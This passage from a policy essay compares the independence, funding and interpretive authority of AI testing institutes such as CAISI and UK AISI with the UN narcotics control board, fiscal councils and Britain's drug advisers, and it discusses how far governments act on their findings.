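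A mandate could require the body to publish each assessment by a fixed date, so that officials could not hide its existence. A minister could remove passages that would help an attacker, but the published version would have to show where the cuts were, and a parliamentary committee with security clearance could read the full text.

### The bills to put CAISI into law

The executive branch created CAISI, and Congress has never formally authorised it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, argued in January that it was "unhealthy" for each new administration to create its own agency, and Kratsios agreed that Congress should put CAISI into law, according to MeriTalk. A bipartisan group of senators introduced a bill to do so in February. In June, Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan published a much larger draft bill, the Great American AI Act, which would authorise $100 million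 a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029 (FedScoop, *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft*).

The version that has got furthest in the House is H.R. 9363, a narrower bill by Obernolte. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the House science committee approved it unanimously on 25 June. It would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called the sum insufficient, but withdrew an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to lift a cap on how many technical experts the centre can hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that caps what bills can authorise for an agency.

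A law would make CAISI harder to abolish and might attract researchers who do not want to join an office that could disappear. It is much less clear that a law would have changed the events of 2026. Reports on these bills describe tasks, money and hiring, but do not mention a fixed term for the director or a right to publish. If a law had given the office only a task and a budget, the White House could still have replaced Burns in a week and stopped CAISI's reports in June.

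Congress might also find it difficult to protect a director from dismissal. In 2020 the Supreme Court struck down the protection that Congress had given the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. A court might treat CAISI's director differently because CAISI, unlike the bureau, cannot punish companies, but the administration would surely contest the protection. A duty to publish would be legally safer, and arguably more useful, since it would also bind an acting director.

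Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027, and any bill that has not passed by then lapses. There is support in both parties, so somebody will probably introduce a new version.

### Money and staff

Estimates of the funding gap between CAISI and UK AISI differ. The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at an eighth of UK AISI's, while Transformer says UK AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding. The difference comes from how CAISI's funding is counted. Congress gives CAISI $10 million a year, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer also counts a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings the total to about $15 million a year.

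UK AISI's £66 million is about $86 million, assuming $1.30 to the pound. That is about 8.6 times CAISI's appropriation and 5.7 times its total with the loan. The total better reflects what CAISI can spend this year, but the appropriation is the better guide to its independence, because the loan will run out and the executive branch controls the fund it came from. Under Obernolte's bill, CAISI would still have less than a quarter of UK AISI's budget.

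A small budget makes a body rely more on what developers tell it, and a budget that someone can cut at short notice also threatens its independence. Members of Hungary's fiscal council, which checked the government's budget plans, had nine-year terms that could not be renewed. After the council criticised the new government's plans in 2010, parliament took away its money and staff, and the long terms gave members little protection. A government can make such cuts harder for its successors by fixing the budget for several years at a time, or by having parliament set it on the advice of a committee that does not answer to the minister.

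Members' pay also affects their independence. The old narcotics board's members received only expenses, although a committee at the 1925 conference had warned that first-rate people would cost money. They later got a small honorarium, and the 1961 treaty promised "adequate remuneration", set by the UN General Assembly. An unpaid member needs another employer, and in a specialised field that employer is likely to have an interest in the findings. The British drugs council still relies mostly on unpaid members. This works tolerably well for university professors, but it would be a bad way to staff an institute that tests AI models, where the obvious other employer is a developer.

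The people who draft a finding can influence it more than the members who approve it. The 1925 convention let the old board nominate its secretary and staff, whom the Secretary-General appointed with the Council's approval. Today the Secretary-General supplies the staff and, under a clause the parties added in 1972, need only consult the Board when appointing its secretary. The secretariat belongs administratively to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime but reports only to the Board on matters of substance.

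That is a sensible way to save money, since a board that meets a few times a year does not need its own personnel department. But the office, rather than the Board, may well decide a drafter's next promotion, and the office needs the goodwill of the governments that fund its projects. The 1925 arrangement was better on this point. A modern institute could share its host's payroll and buildings while keeping the right to hire, promote and dismiss its own scientists.

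### What studies of fiscal councils found

Two AI institutes and one narcotics board are too few to compare statistically, but there are more fiscal councils. These councils check whether a government's economic forecasts are realistic and whether its budget follows the rules. Like the Board, they mostly cannot make the government change anything.

In *Over-optimistic Official Forecasts and Fiscal Rules in the Eurozone* (2013), Frankel and Schreger compared European governments' budget forecasts with the actual results. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, especially in eurozone countries whose deficits were already above the permitted 3% of national income. Those governments kept predicting a rapid improvement that did not happen. The bias was smaller in eurozone countries where an independent institution supplied the budget forecasts.

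Two economists then at the International Monetary Fund, Debrun and Kinda, looked at design in *Strengthening Post-Crisis Fiscal Credibility* (2014), using a new dataset of 29 councils. Better budget balances and more accurate forecasts went with councils that had particular features:

- operational independence from politicians;
- a role in producing or publicly assessing the forecasts;
- an explicit task of monitoring the budget rules;
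- a strong presence in public debate.

In *Independent Fiscal Councils* (2019), Beetsma, Debrun and colleagues used an updated dataset of 39 councils. They studied the councils' effects using the budget plans that EU governments submit each year, and found that countries with a council had more accurate and less optimistic forecasts and kept to their fiscal rules more often.

This correlation may well not be causal, though it is encouraging for anyone who wants to give experts independence and a right to publish. A country whose voters care about sound budgets is more likely to create a strong council, and would probably have had better budgets even without one. Many European governments also set up their councils in the years after the financial crisis, when bond markets and new EU rules were pushing them to cut deficits, which could explain the better budgets. EU law required eurozone countries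 to have independent monitors, which makes it less likely that only countries already committed to sound budgets set them up, but the requirement arrived at the same time as the other pressures.

The effects of individual features are even harder to separate. Independent councils also tend to be well staffed and often in the news, and with only 29 or 39 councils to compare, no statistical method can identify with much confidence which feature is responsible for their success. Media presence could also result from success, since journalists quote councils that governments take seriously.

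A loss of independence could also go unnoticed for much longer in an AI institute than in a fiscal council. Everybody learns the actual deficit within a year or two, which exposes a council that has been flattering the government. If an AI institute declares a model safe and nothing happens, that may only mean that nobody tried to misuse it. This makes it more important that outsiders can see an AI institute's methods and results.

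### Closeness to ministers

The best argument against all this protection is that an office kept at a distance from government gets ignored. Some people told the Associated Press that bringing CAISI's officials closer to the President could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money, according to La Nación's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*.

CAISI's history partly supports them. It sat in a standards agency inside the Commerce Department, some distance from the White House, and other officials largely bypassed it when deciding whether to restrict new models. Transformer considers UK AISI more influential across government and notes its close personal links there. Jade Leung advised the Prime Minister on AI while she was the institute's chief technology officer, and the interim director the government appointed in September 2025 came from GCHQ, the signals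 intelligence agency.

An institute can advise a minister closely without giving the minister control over its findings. CAISI's director could brief the President every week and still publish the same assessment the President had read. In Britain, Leung can explain a test result to the Prime Minister better than any official who was not involved in the test. This access becomes awkward when the same person approves a finding and then advises the government on whether to act on it, because she may start to write findings that suit her advice. UK AISI could have somebody else approve its findings and still benefit from Leung's access.

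Closeness also depends on individuals. An office that gains influence through a powerful official loses it when that official leaves. Cairncross left within weeks of the news that CAISI's senior staff would report to him. An institute that trades independence for influence should at least get the influence first. CAISI had already given up publication in June in exchange for its new position, and by November there was no sign of the extra money.

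### Ties to the developers

The same weakness that exposes CAISI to the White House makes it dependent on the companies it tests. When officials stopped its reports, OpenAI was among those who defended it to the administration. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, told reporters that CAISI could do sophisticated testing. He was probably right, and OpenAI may sincerely want a competent government tester. But CAISI's staff now know that OpenAI is one of their main political supporters, and a harsh report on its models would put that support at risk.

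An institute that needs a developer's permission to test its next model has a reason to go easy on the current one, even if nobody at the institute wants a job there. The problem is worse for independent testing firms, because a developer can limit what they see or stop hiring them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group that works on technology, told the Associated Press that it was unclear what role government testing had if companies were also encouraged to set up their own evaluations. One answer is that the law can give a public body a right of access, so that it no longer needs the developer's permission, whereas a firm that depends on developers' fees will still want to be hired again.

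Staff exchange is harder to deal with, because these institutes need people who have built advanced models. Kratsios told Congress that CAISI should recruit talented people for "tours of duty", meaning temporary jobs in government. Many of them will then go to work for a developer, so an evaluator on a two-year tour may be examining a future employer from the first day. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Revive Bill to Codify Federal AI Standards Center*, the Senate bill would require audits of temporary fellows, which would be a first step.

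A ban on joining any tested company for a year or two afterwards would be more effective, but it would put off the researchers an institute most wants. A less restrictive rule would stop evaluators from testing a company they had recently worked for, and require them to declare any talks about a job immediately and hand over the affected work. An institute with 100 technical staff can arrange this, but one with a third as many may have nobody left who is both qualified and free of ties, which is another drawback of a small budget.

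CAISI's official purpose also pulls it towards industry. When Lutnick renamed it in 2025, he made it the industry's main point of contact in government and told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, notes that the original institute had also aimed to work with universities and civil society, but had struggled to take their concerns about discrimination seriously. An office that promotes American AI abroad will find it awkward to report publicly that an American model is dangerous.

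The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974, because too few people trusted it to do both. Some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI out of the Commerce Department, whose job is to promote economic growth, and into the departments of Energy, War or State. Energy has the most relevant laboratories, but it also has a supercomputing agreement with AI companies, so it would have its own reasons to stay on good terms with them.

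## Whether the body may interpret the rules it monitors

A monitor has to decide what a rule means before it can find a breach. This takes little judgement when the rule is a calculation, like the 1961 narcotics treaty's annual limit on manufacture and imports, but a lot when the rule is a vague phrase. Article 4 of the same treaty obliges governments to limit the use of drugs to "medical and scientific purposes", which the treaty does not define. If the Board announces that a country has broken Article 4, it also announces what those words mean, and the country cannot appeal to a higher body.

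The Board has long considered interpreting the rules part of its job. Bewley-Taylor and Trace quote its vice-president as saying in 1971 that a computer could do the work if the Board existed only to record statistics. He was right that monitoring takes judgement. The critics worry that experts whom nobody can overrule on the meaning of a rule can make policy and present it as fact.

### From watchdog to guardian

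Bewley-Taylor and Trace argued in 2006 that the Board had turned from a watchdog of the drug treaties into their guardian. In their terms, a watchdog describes the drug situation and points out where national policies and the treaties conflict, while a guardian defends the treaties, as it reads them, against governments that want to try something else. They consider most of the Board's reporting accurate, but object that it often wrote as if the treaties gave governments no discretion over illegal drugs and the people who use them, when the treaties give them a lot.

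They place the change in the mid-1990s. Paul Reuter, an early president, used to finish presenting his report to the Commission on Narcotic Drugs with "Gentlemen, you are the judges". As late as 1994 the Board told governments that the treaties made coca tea illegal, although the diplomats who adopted them had not intended this, and asked the Commission to resolve the matter. But in his foreword to the report for 2002, President Philip Emafo accused supporters of legalisation and harm reduction of campaigning with "missionary zeal". (Harm reduction means making drug use less dangerous for people who will not or cannot stop, for example by giving them clean needles.)

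Bewley-Taylor and Trace suggest several causes, including strong personalities and pressure from governments, but they consider the Commission the main one. Its member governments avoided contentious questions, so nobody told the Board how much flexibility the treaties allowed. Some observers think the Board filled this gap reluctantly, and others think it seized the opportunity. In either case, when a political body will not interpret its own rules, the body that monitors them has to do it instead.

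A 2008 study by the International Drug Policy Consortium, *Current Tensions and Options for Reform*, adds a legal argument. The UN's official commentary on the 1972 amendments says that the Board may raise with a government any question related to the treaty's aims, but may advise the government only if it asks. Outside the Article 14 procedure for serious failures, the Board may not recommend remedies without the government's agreement. On this reading, the Board had no authority for much of its public criticism of national policies.

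The study also accuses the Board of doing the World Health Organization's work. In 2007 the Board called on governments to control ketamine, an anaesthetic, although the organisation's experts had found too little evidence of harm from abuse to justify control. The secretary of the experts' committee told the Commission he was "astonished".

Secrecy makes these disputes harder to settle. The Board published no minutes and no legal analysis, and it kept confidential the thousands of letters it sent to governments each year. The treaties require confidentiality only for procedures such as Article 14, where it protects the government concerned. The Board, which writes its own rules of procedure, chose to keep the rest confidential. According to the consortium, no member since 2001 had any training in international law. A president of the Board had warned in 1999 that such experience was essential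 for judging how governments performed under the treaties.

### The Board's reply

Emafo and the Board's secretary, Koli Kouame, defended its methods at a press conference in March 2007. Kouame said governments had wanted independent experts to assess their compliance objectively, and that the Board met in private because it was "unique in international relations". Emafo said the Board's mandate was to talk to governments, not to civil society. The consortium answers that seven UN committees of independent experts monitor human rights treaties in much the same way but far more openly. That seems a sufficient answer on secrecy, since one of those committees covers torture, which is at least as sensitive as drug policy.

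The Board has a better defence in the text of the treaty. Since 1972, Article 9 has required it to work with governments to limit the use of drugs to medicine and science and to prevent illicit use. It could hardly do this without forming a view of what governments permit. Article 15 provides for an annual report with any observations and recommendations the Board wants to make. The commentary that the critics cite is useful evidence of what the drafters meant, but it isn't part of the treaty.

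The Board did not condemn every form of harm reduction. In its report for 2003, it accepted that the treaties allowed needle exchange and substitution treatment, in which doctors give heroin users a safer opiate such as methadone. But its presidents did not always sound like neutral interpreters of the treaties. Hamid Ghodse wrote in 1998 that media coverage of the annual reports helped to "bring about or accelerate changes" that the Board wanted in particular countries.

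### Supervised consumption rooms

In a supervised consumption room, people inject or smoke drugs they bought illegally, while staff provide clean equipment and treat overdoses. Cities in Germany, Switzerland and Australia had opened such rooms by the early 2000s. The Board objected that the rooms violated the treaties' central principle, which limits drugs to medical and scientific purposes. It also argued, in its report for 1999, that a government that allowed them could be "facilitating, aiding and/or abetting" crimes, including possession and trafficking.

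The first argument depends on whether the medical purpose is judged by the drug use or by the nurse's work, and the treaty does not settle this. Someone who injects street heroin is not using it for a medical purpose, because no doctor prescribed it, but the nurse who watches for an overdose is giving medical care. The second argument is weaker, because the 1988 convention's duty to punish people who help with drug crimes covers only intentional help, and a government that opens a supervised injection room intends to prevent deaths and infections.

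In 2002 the Board asked the legal section of the UN's drug control programme for an opinion. From the extracts that the consortium published, its reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. The treaties oblige governments to take all practicable measures to prevent drug abuse and to treat and rehabilitate people who use drugs.
2. They do not define prevention, treatment or rehabilitation, so compliance depends on how each government interprets those words, and practice varies widely.
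3. The 1988 convention lets governments base their measures on UN recommendations. The General Assembly had recommended policies that reduce the adverse consequences of drug abuse as well as drug use itself.
4. A government could therefore defend needle exchange, substitution treatment and injection rooms as compatible with the treaties.

The lawyers added that the Board could act when it found "irrefutable" breaches. The Board never released the opinion and continued to condemn the rooms.

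The consortium overstates the lawyers' conclusions by calling them "unequivocal". The extracts are full of phrases such as "it could easily be argued", which lawyers use when they think a position is defensible. The opinion established that the governments' reading was defensible, but not that the Board's was wrong. This was still damaging to the Board, because it had presented its reading as the only one and kept the opinion from the governments it was criticising.

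In its report for 2003, the Board also cited German data to argue that there was little evidence that the rooms got people into treatment or reduced deaths. At about the same time, the European Union's drug monitoring centre concluded that they reduced risky behaviour and could help to reduce overdose deaths. Bewley-Taylor and Trace complain that the Board used the evidence selectively. If the treaty banned the rooms, it would make no difference whether they worked, so by disputing their effectiveness the Board had moved from interpreting the rule to judging the policy.

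The Board did something similar with medical cannabis. In the same report, it noted that the treaties leave governments to define "medical and scientific purposes", then urged them not to allow medical use unless research had conclusively shown a benefit. The word "conclusively" came from the Board, not the treaty, though the advice may have been medically prudent.

In its report for 2016, the Board accepted that consumption rooms could comply with the treaties on certain conditions. The rooms had to aim at reducing harm, lead people towards treatment and rehabilitation, and avoid condoning or encouraging drug use. Governments had not amended the treaties in the meantime, and no court had ruled on the question. The new position is more consistent than the old one with the duty to treat drug users. But the treaties don't contain these conditions either, so both the strict reading and the lenient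 one were the Board's own.

### Cannabis and the death penalty

The disputes over cannabis show that some of the Board's readings of the treaties are easier to contest than others. In the Netherlands, possession remained an offence, but prosecutors gave the lowest priority to amounts of up to 5 grams and tolerated licensed coffee shops that held up to 500 grams. The Board wrote in its report for 1997 that the system might amount to "indirect incitement". The Dutch replied that the treaties require a country to make possession an offence but contain no rule on how vigorously it must prosecute. In 2003 the Board criticised Britain for moving cannabis to a less serious legal class, although possession remained illegal. Bob Ainsworth, the minister responsible, told MPs that UN bodies should rely on "evidence, fact and legal basis" and that he knew of no legal basis for the criticism.

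Canada went much further in October 2018, when it legalised cannabis for recreational use, which is hard to describe as a medical or scientific purpose. The Board called legalisation "incompatible" with Canada's treaty obligations, and this time the government largely agreed. Chrystia Freeland, then foreign minister, had told a Senate committee in May that the new law would contravene some of those obligations, and that "we have to be honest about that".

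Campaigners still object that the Board defends a prohibition system that has failed for sixty years. They may be right about the system, but that is a reason to change the treaty. A monitor that declared Canada compliant because it disliked the rule would be making policy as much as one that invented a breach.

The Board's critics wanted it to interpret its mandate more broadly on the death penalty, which the drug treaties do not mention. Kouame said in 2007 that the Board was not set up for human rights and would not talk about them. In 2008 the consortium complained that the Board had never criticised China for executing drug dealers in public to mark the UN's annual day against drug abuse. The consortium argued that UN members' obligations under the UN Charter, which include promoting human rights, prevail over their obligations under other treaties, so a UN monitor cannot read the drug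 treaties in isolation.

The Board eventually moved towards this view. In March 2014 it called on countries to consider abolishing the death penalty for drug offences, and it returned to the subject in its report for 2015. Many people who had accused it of exceeding its mandate on consumption rooms welcomed the change. The two positions can be consistent, because the Charter takes priority and the treaties do not clearly ban the rooms. But holding both lets an expert body decide which other laws are relevant to its task, and a future Board could use the same freedom for purposes these critics dislike.

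### Bodies told to stay off policy

One way to avoid these quarrels is to tell experts to report evidence and leave policy alone. UK AISI took this approach in its trends report of December 2025. Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body* notes that the institute was careful not to present the report as a set of policy recommendations. The report instead gave measurements, for example that AI models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from less than 10% two years earlier.

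The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) places a similar restriction on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which produces one summary report a year that must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The panel's 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. They analyse existing research and may consult outside experts informally, but the terms give them no right to demand information from a government or company or to test a model. They do not monitor compliance, so they have no treaty to interpret.

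The UN General Assembly adopted this weak mandate without a vote in August 2025. Still, the Philippine newspaper Inquirer quotes an American representative, Lovelace, as saying that the United States would not "cede authority over AI" to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence. The panel has no authority over AI, so weak powers evidently do not protect a body from suspicion. She also objected that the UN had chosen the members in a "nontransparent way". Secretary-General António Guterres said he had selected them from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review by three UN bodies.

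The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first report, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. Its central warning, according to the page that introduces it, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI* reports that the panel also found that most countries, including rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable new models. The panel has that expertise but lacks the access it would need to check a developer's claim that its next model is safe.

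Its members did not avoid policy entirely. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* quotes the panel's finding that stronger independent evaluation, international cooperation and common standards "are needed" to keep AI safe and accountable. That is close to a recommendation, though a mild one that leaves governments to decide what the standards should be. Guterres was blunter at the launch, telling governments, "Do not wait" (United Nations, 2026). This is probably the right division of labour, since Guterres is a political figure and can defend a call to act without putting the scientists' neutrality in doubt.

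Choosing what to include also takes judgement. Maria Ressa, the panel's co-chair, said that the panel required broad scientific consensus to include a finding, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). This protects the panel from accusations of alarmism but delays warnings about new dangers, because researchers need time to agree. The panel warns that by the time the evidence on AI is clear, it may be too late to act. A body that required less agreement would warn earlier but be wrong more often, and science alone cannot determine which is better.

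The panel also has to interpret its own mandate, which excludes military AI. A model that can find security flaws in a hospital's network can also find them in an army's, so someone has to decide whether the mandate covers research on it.

### Who turns a measurement into a breach

A measurement can show a breach only if someone has set a limit. UK AISI's directors warned Burnham about existing safety techniques, but no British law defines what would count as adequate.

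The parties to the narcotics treaty wrote the formula for the annual limit, governments propose the estimates, and the Board examines them. AI developers already propose their own limits in their safety policies, but nobody has the job of setting the rules for those limits or examining them. Parliament could decide which dangers a policy must cover and how a developer must express each limit. UK AISI could examine each proposed limit and publish a stricter one if it thought the developer's too lax. The developer would not have to adopt the institute's limit, but it would have to explain to customers why it preferred its own.

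Even a precise limit leaves open choices about testing. Suppose the rule is that a model must not be able to complete a certain cyber attack, and a model succeeds in 20% of attempts. With one attempt, it has an 80% chance of passing the test. With ten independent attempts, it has about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of completing the attack at least once and so failing the test. If the rule does not fix the number of attempts, the tester in effect decides whether the model is legal. The same is true of how much computing the model may use and which tools it has.

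### Limits set by the political organ

The most direct remedy is for politicians to set these limits themselves. That would have prevented much of the dispute over consumption rooms. The Commission could have resolved that a room complies if its staff offer treatment and do not supply drugs, and the Board could then have checked whether a given room met those conditions.

But the Commission did not do this, probably because its members disagreed. Treaty language is often vague for the same reason. A national government can legislate with a majority, so this remedy should work better for AI institutes than for UN bodies.

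AI limits go out of date quickly. Suppose a minister had ruled in 2023 that no model may complete more than a quarter of apprentice-level cyber tasks. By the end of 2025 ordinary advanced models would have broken the rule, and he would have had to ban them or raise the limit. Each limit should therefore expire after a year or so unless the minister renews it after the institute publishes advice on whether it still measures anything dangerous. Parliament can at least see when he lets a limit lapse.

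### Published reasons and dissents

A mandate could require the body to separate fact from interpretation in everything it publishes. For a consumption room, the Board would first describe what happens there, then explain how it reads Article 4, and then say what it thinks the government should do. A government could accept the description and dispute the interpretation. The parties could also extend Article 14's rule on dissenting views to every finding of a breach.

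The consortium wants the Board to go further and publish its minutes, country visit reports and letters to governments, unless the country concerned asks for confidentiality. It also wants the annual report to include a fair account of governments' explanations. These proposals would have revealed the 2002 opinion, or at least shown that the Board had no legal analysis to counter it.

Board members who can stand for re-election risk losing votes if they sign a dissent. If a member signs one that favours consumption rooms, governments that oppose the rooms will know whom to vote against. Publishing the dissenters' arguments and number, but not their names, would avoid most of this risk.

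Published reasons make it easier to notice when experts are making policy, though they do not stop them from doing so. This is still very useful, because the Board's influence in these disputes came largely from the impression that it was reporting settled law.

### A separate route for legal questions

Article 48 of the 1961 treaty already lets governments that disagree about its meaning go to the International Court of Justice if they cannot first settle the matter between themselves. The Court's ruling would bind them, though it would not formally overturn the Board's finding. But governments do not appear to have used Article 48. The Board disagreed with Germany and Australia over consumption rooms, but it could not sue them because it is not a state, and no other government cared enough about a clinic in Frankfurt or Sydney to bring a case.

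The Economic and Social Council could instead ask the court for an advisory opinion. That requires a majority of governments to want an answer, and some prefer the ambiguity.

An arrangement closer to the 2002 opinion would be more practical. The Board or the government it criticises could put a question of interpretation to a small panel of independent lawyers, who would have 60 days to answer. The panel would publish its opinion when it sent it to the Board. The Board could still disagree, but it would have to give its reasons, and the Commission could settle the matter by resolution if it had the will to do so. This would cost very little, and it would correct the worst feature of the 2002 episode, which was that the Board could hide the legal advice it had asked for.

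An AI institute has less need for a special panel, because national courts can interpret a statute. But a court might take a year to decide whether a rule on "models" covers an agent with access to the internet, and the developer may want to release the agent next month. Parliament could let the institute's published interpretation stand until a court rules otherwise, with a fast hearing for any developer who disputes it. This would give the institute real power in the meantime, so it should apply only to limits that Parliament itself has set.

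## Whether governments act on findings they are free to ignore

Bewley-Taylor and Trace report that by 2006 the narcotics board had threatened action against countries five times, and that each country backed down before the Board recommended an embargo, its strongest threat. Herbert Schaepe, the Board's secretary from 1991 to 2004, said the country concerned "did not want to be named at the Economic and Social Council" as a treaty breaker.

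Five out of five is weaker evidence than it sounds, because proceedings under Article 14 begin in confidence and outsiders can't easily check how much these countries conceded. Schaepe also had a reason to present his own office as effective. The Board chose the cases, too, and if it threatened only governments that it expected to give way, it could have a perfect record but little influence over other governments.

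More is known about Australia, which the Board never formally moved to sanction. In the late 1990s, when parts of the country were planning heroin injecting rooms, the Board signalled that Australia could eventually face an embargo on its opiate exports. Tasmania has a lucrative trade in growing opium poppies for drug companies. Bewley-Taylor and Trace write that the Board's stance caused confusion and delayed the rooms.

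Sydney opened one anyway in 2001, and no embargo followed. The threat probably had some effect because Australian politicians were already divided. John Howard's national government, which was responsible for complying with the treaty, disliked the rooms that some state and territory governments wanted. The Board gave opponents another argument, about Tasmanian farmers' incomes.

### Afghanistan since 2000

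The Board invoked Article 14 against Afghanistan in 2000 and said so in its annual reports. That July the Taliban, who ruled most of the country, banned opium poppies, and the opium harvest fell from about 3,300 tonnes to under 200 the next year. It is hard to credit the Board with this, because the UN Security Council had already imposed sanctions on the Taliban, who also wanted foreign recognition. After the Taliban lost power in late 2001, farmers planted poppies again, and by 2007 the country was producing more than 8,000 tonnes of opium a year.

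The new government did not reject the Board's finding, but it had little control over much of the countryside where poppies grew. The Board eventually invoked Article 14 bis, which lets it ask UN bodies to help a country. It did so with the Afghan government's agreement, as a "serious call" for more assistance (UN Information Service, 2019). The Board's president, Cornelis de Joncheere, took the appeal to the Economic and Social Council in July 2019. He argued that efforts to stabilise Afghanistan would fail unless they dealt with the opium economy (UN Information Service, 2019). In 2021 the Board was still worried that the situation was getting worse.

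The next steep fall came after the Taliban returned to power and banned poppies again in April 2022. A UN survey found that the area under poppies shrank by about 95% between 2022 and 2023. The two largest reductions therefore came under the Taliban, who had their own reasons for them. The government that worked with the Board for almost twenty years could not achieve a reduction on that scale. Naming a country puts useful pressure on its government only if that government can do what the Board asks.

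### States that legalised cannabis

Uruguay legalised cannabis in December 2013. The Board's then president, Raymond Yans, accused it of a "pirate" attitude to the treaties, and President José Mujica replied in similar terms. Uruguay kept its law but had more trouble with banks. When pharmacies began selling cannabis in 2017, local banks threatened to close the pharmacies' accounts because the American banks they dealt with could not lawfully handle the money.

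Canada followed in 2018, having admitted that its law legalising cannabis would contravene the drug control treaties. Several American states had already legalised the drug, and other countries have done so since. The International Narcotics Control Board (INCB) devoted the first chapter of a later annual report to the trend and acknowledged in the foreword that a "growing number of States" now permit non-medical use.

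*The spectre of Article 14* (2023), by IDPC, the drug policy consortium that had criticised the Board's secrecy, notes that comments by the Board's president about these markets drew attention to its enforcement powers. But the Board's visible response has been to talk with governments. In 2023 it sent missions to Canada, Uruguay and the United States and said it was "pleased to work with" their governments.

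Complying would have required these states to give up more than the states that gave way did. A government can tighten its export permits without anyone at home noticing. But Canada's government had won an election on a promise to legalise cannabis, and would have had to break that promise. An embargo was also a weak threat, because it would have cut off medicines to patients whom the Board is supposed to protect. And each new country that legalised made the others stand out less as violators. IDPC observes that treaty breaches are an "unexceptional feature of international law", which makes a public finding of breach less embarrassing than Schaepe's account suggests.

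This explanation is partly a guess, because little is public about what the Board demanded in the five earlier cases. But the Australian case supports it, since the national government cared much less about injecting rooms than about opium exports.

Chewing coca leaf is an old custom in the Andes, and the Board had long objected to it in Bolivia. Bolivia kept its policy and changed its obligations instead, by leaving the 1961 treaty and rejoining in 2013 with a reservation that allows the practice. Anyone who counts only compliance and defiance would miss this outcome, although it is arguably the most honest one. Bolivia responded to the finding by settling the conflict between its law and the treaty, but not in the way the Board wanted.

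### Britain's drug advisers

British ministers have accepted some of the advice of the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs and rejected the rest. The table lists eight of the best-known decisions.

| Year of advice | What the council advised | What ministers did |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | Move cannabis to a less serious class | Accepted, from 2004 |
| 2008 | Keep cannabis in that class | Refused |
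| 2009 | Move ecstasy to a less serious class | Refused |
| 2010 | Ban mephedrone, a new stimulant | Accepted within weeks |
| 2013 | Leave khat legal | Refused |
| 2013 | Move ketamine to a more serious class | Accepted |
| 2020 | Move the sedative GHB to a more serious class | Accepted |
| 2023 | Keep nitrous oxide out of the main drugs law | Refused |

Ministers accepted half of this advice, but that overall rate is not very informative because they accepted all three recommendations for stricter control and only one of the five for leniency. They announced a ban on nitrous oxide within a month of the council advising against one.

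Eight famous cases are not a fair sample, because the council also gives a good deal of uncontroversial advice on new synthetic drugs, which ministers usually take. A full count would give a higher acceptance rate, but mostly because ministers and scientists agree about dangerous new opioids. Where they disagreed, ministers usually did what they already wanted to do, and the voters they cared about probably approved.

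### What an adoption rate measures

The US National Transportation Safety Board has a much better record. By its own count, recipients have adopted more than 80% of its recommendations. Its findings are specific and often follow widely reported deaths, and few politicians want to defend the safety defects it identifies.

The rate also depends on when it is measured, and it doesn't show why a government acted. Around 1970, after a fatal collision in Connecticut, investigators called for technology that stops a train automatically when its driver misses a signal, and they repeated the call for decades. Congress required the technology in 2008, after a collision in California killed 25 people, and the railways finished installing it in 2020. The recommendation would have counted as a failure in 2007 and counts as a success today, though the California collision probably did more than the first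 report to change the law.

Advisory bodies can also raise their adoption rate by asking for less change. Suppose one body makes 20 recommendations and the government adopts 16, or 80%. If officials had already planned 12 of those 16, the body changed 4 decisions. A bolder body makes 20 recommendations that nobody had planned, and the government adopts 8. The second body changed twice as many decisions as the first, though its adoption rate is 40%.

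Published acceptance rates don't distinguish these two bodies, because nobody records what officials had already planned. The rates also omit cases where a government fixes a problem early because it knows the experts will find it. A simple count gives a new leaflet the same weight as a new law, so a minister can accept nineteen cheap proposals, reject an expensive one and claim a 95% acceptance rate.

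An evaluator could better judge whether a finding changed a decision by asking officials to record their plans before they receive it. An AI developer, for example, could record its planned release date and safeguards on the day it hands over a model for testing. If either changed after the test, the finding would be the most likely reason, though a rival's launch or a bug could also explain the change.

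### CAISI and three release decisions

In 2026 the US government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. CAISI was only peripherally involved in these decisions, according to Transformer.

The Commerce Department formally took the decision on Mythos and Fable, but Transformer describes a struggle for influence behind it, involving the former AI czar David Sacks, the White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, several business leaders and, to a lesser extent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before Anthropic took it offline, and Chris Fall, then the centre's director, was reportedly briefed on what it could do. Politico named seven officials who took part in the early discussions, none of them from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic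 and administration officials the following Monday, but it was Bessent and Wiles who pressed the department to work with the company on reopening access.

This account depends partly on unnamed sources, and Lutnick or someone else may have passed on CAISI's results. CAISI, as a testing centre, also should not be expected to decide whether to bar foreigners from using a model. It can measure how well the model breaks into networks, but the decision involves trade and diplomacy as well as security.

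Nobody outside the government can tell whether the decision followed CAISI's evidence or contradicted it, because the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments that same month. Transformer notes that neither federal officials nor developers are legally obliged to listen to CAISI. An official who ignores an unpublished finding from an advisory body does not have to explain why to anyone.

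More money would not necessarily change this. Even the draft Great American AI Act, which would have given CAISI a role in licensing independent auditors, would not have required companies to adopt their auditors' recommendations.

### Developers and UK AISI

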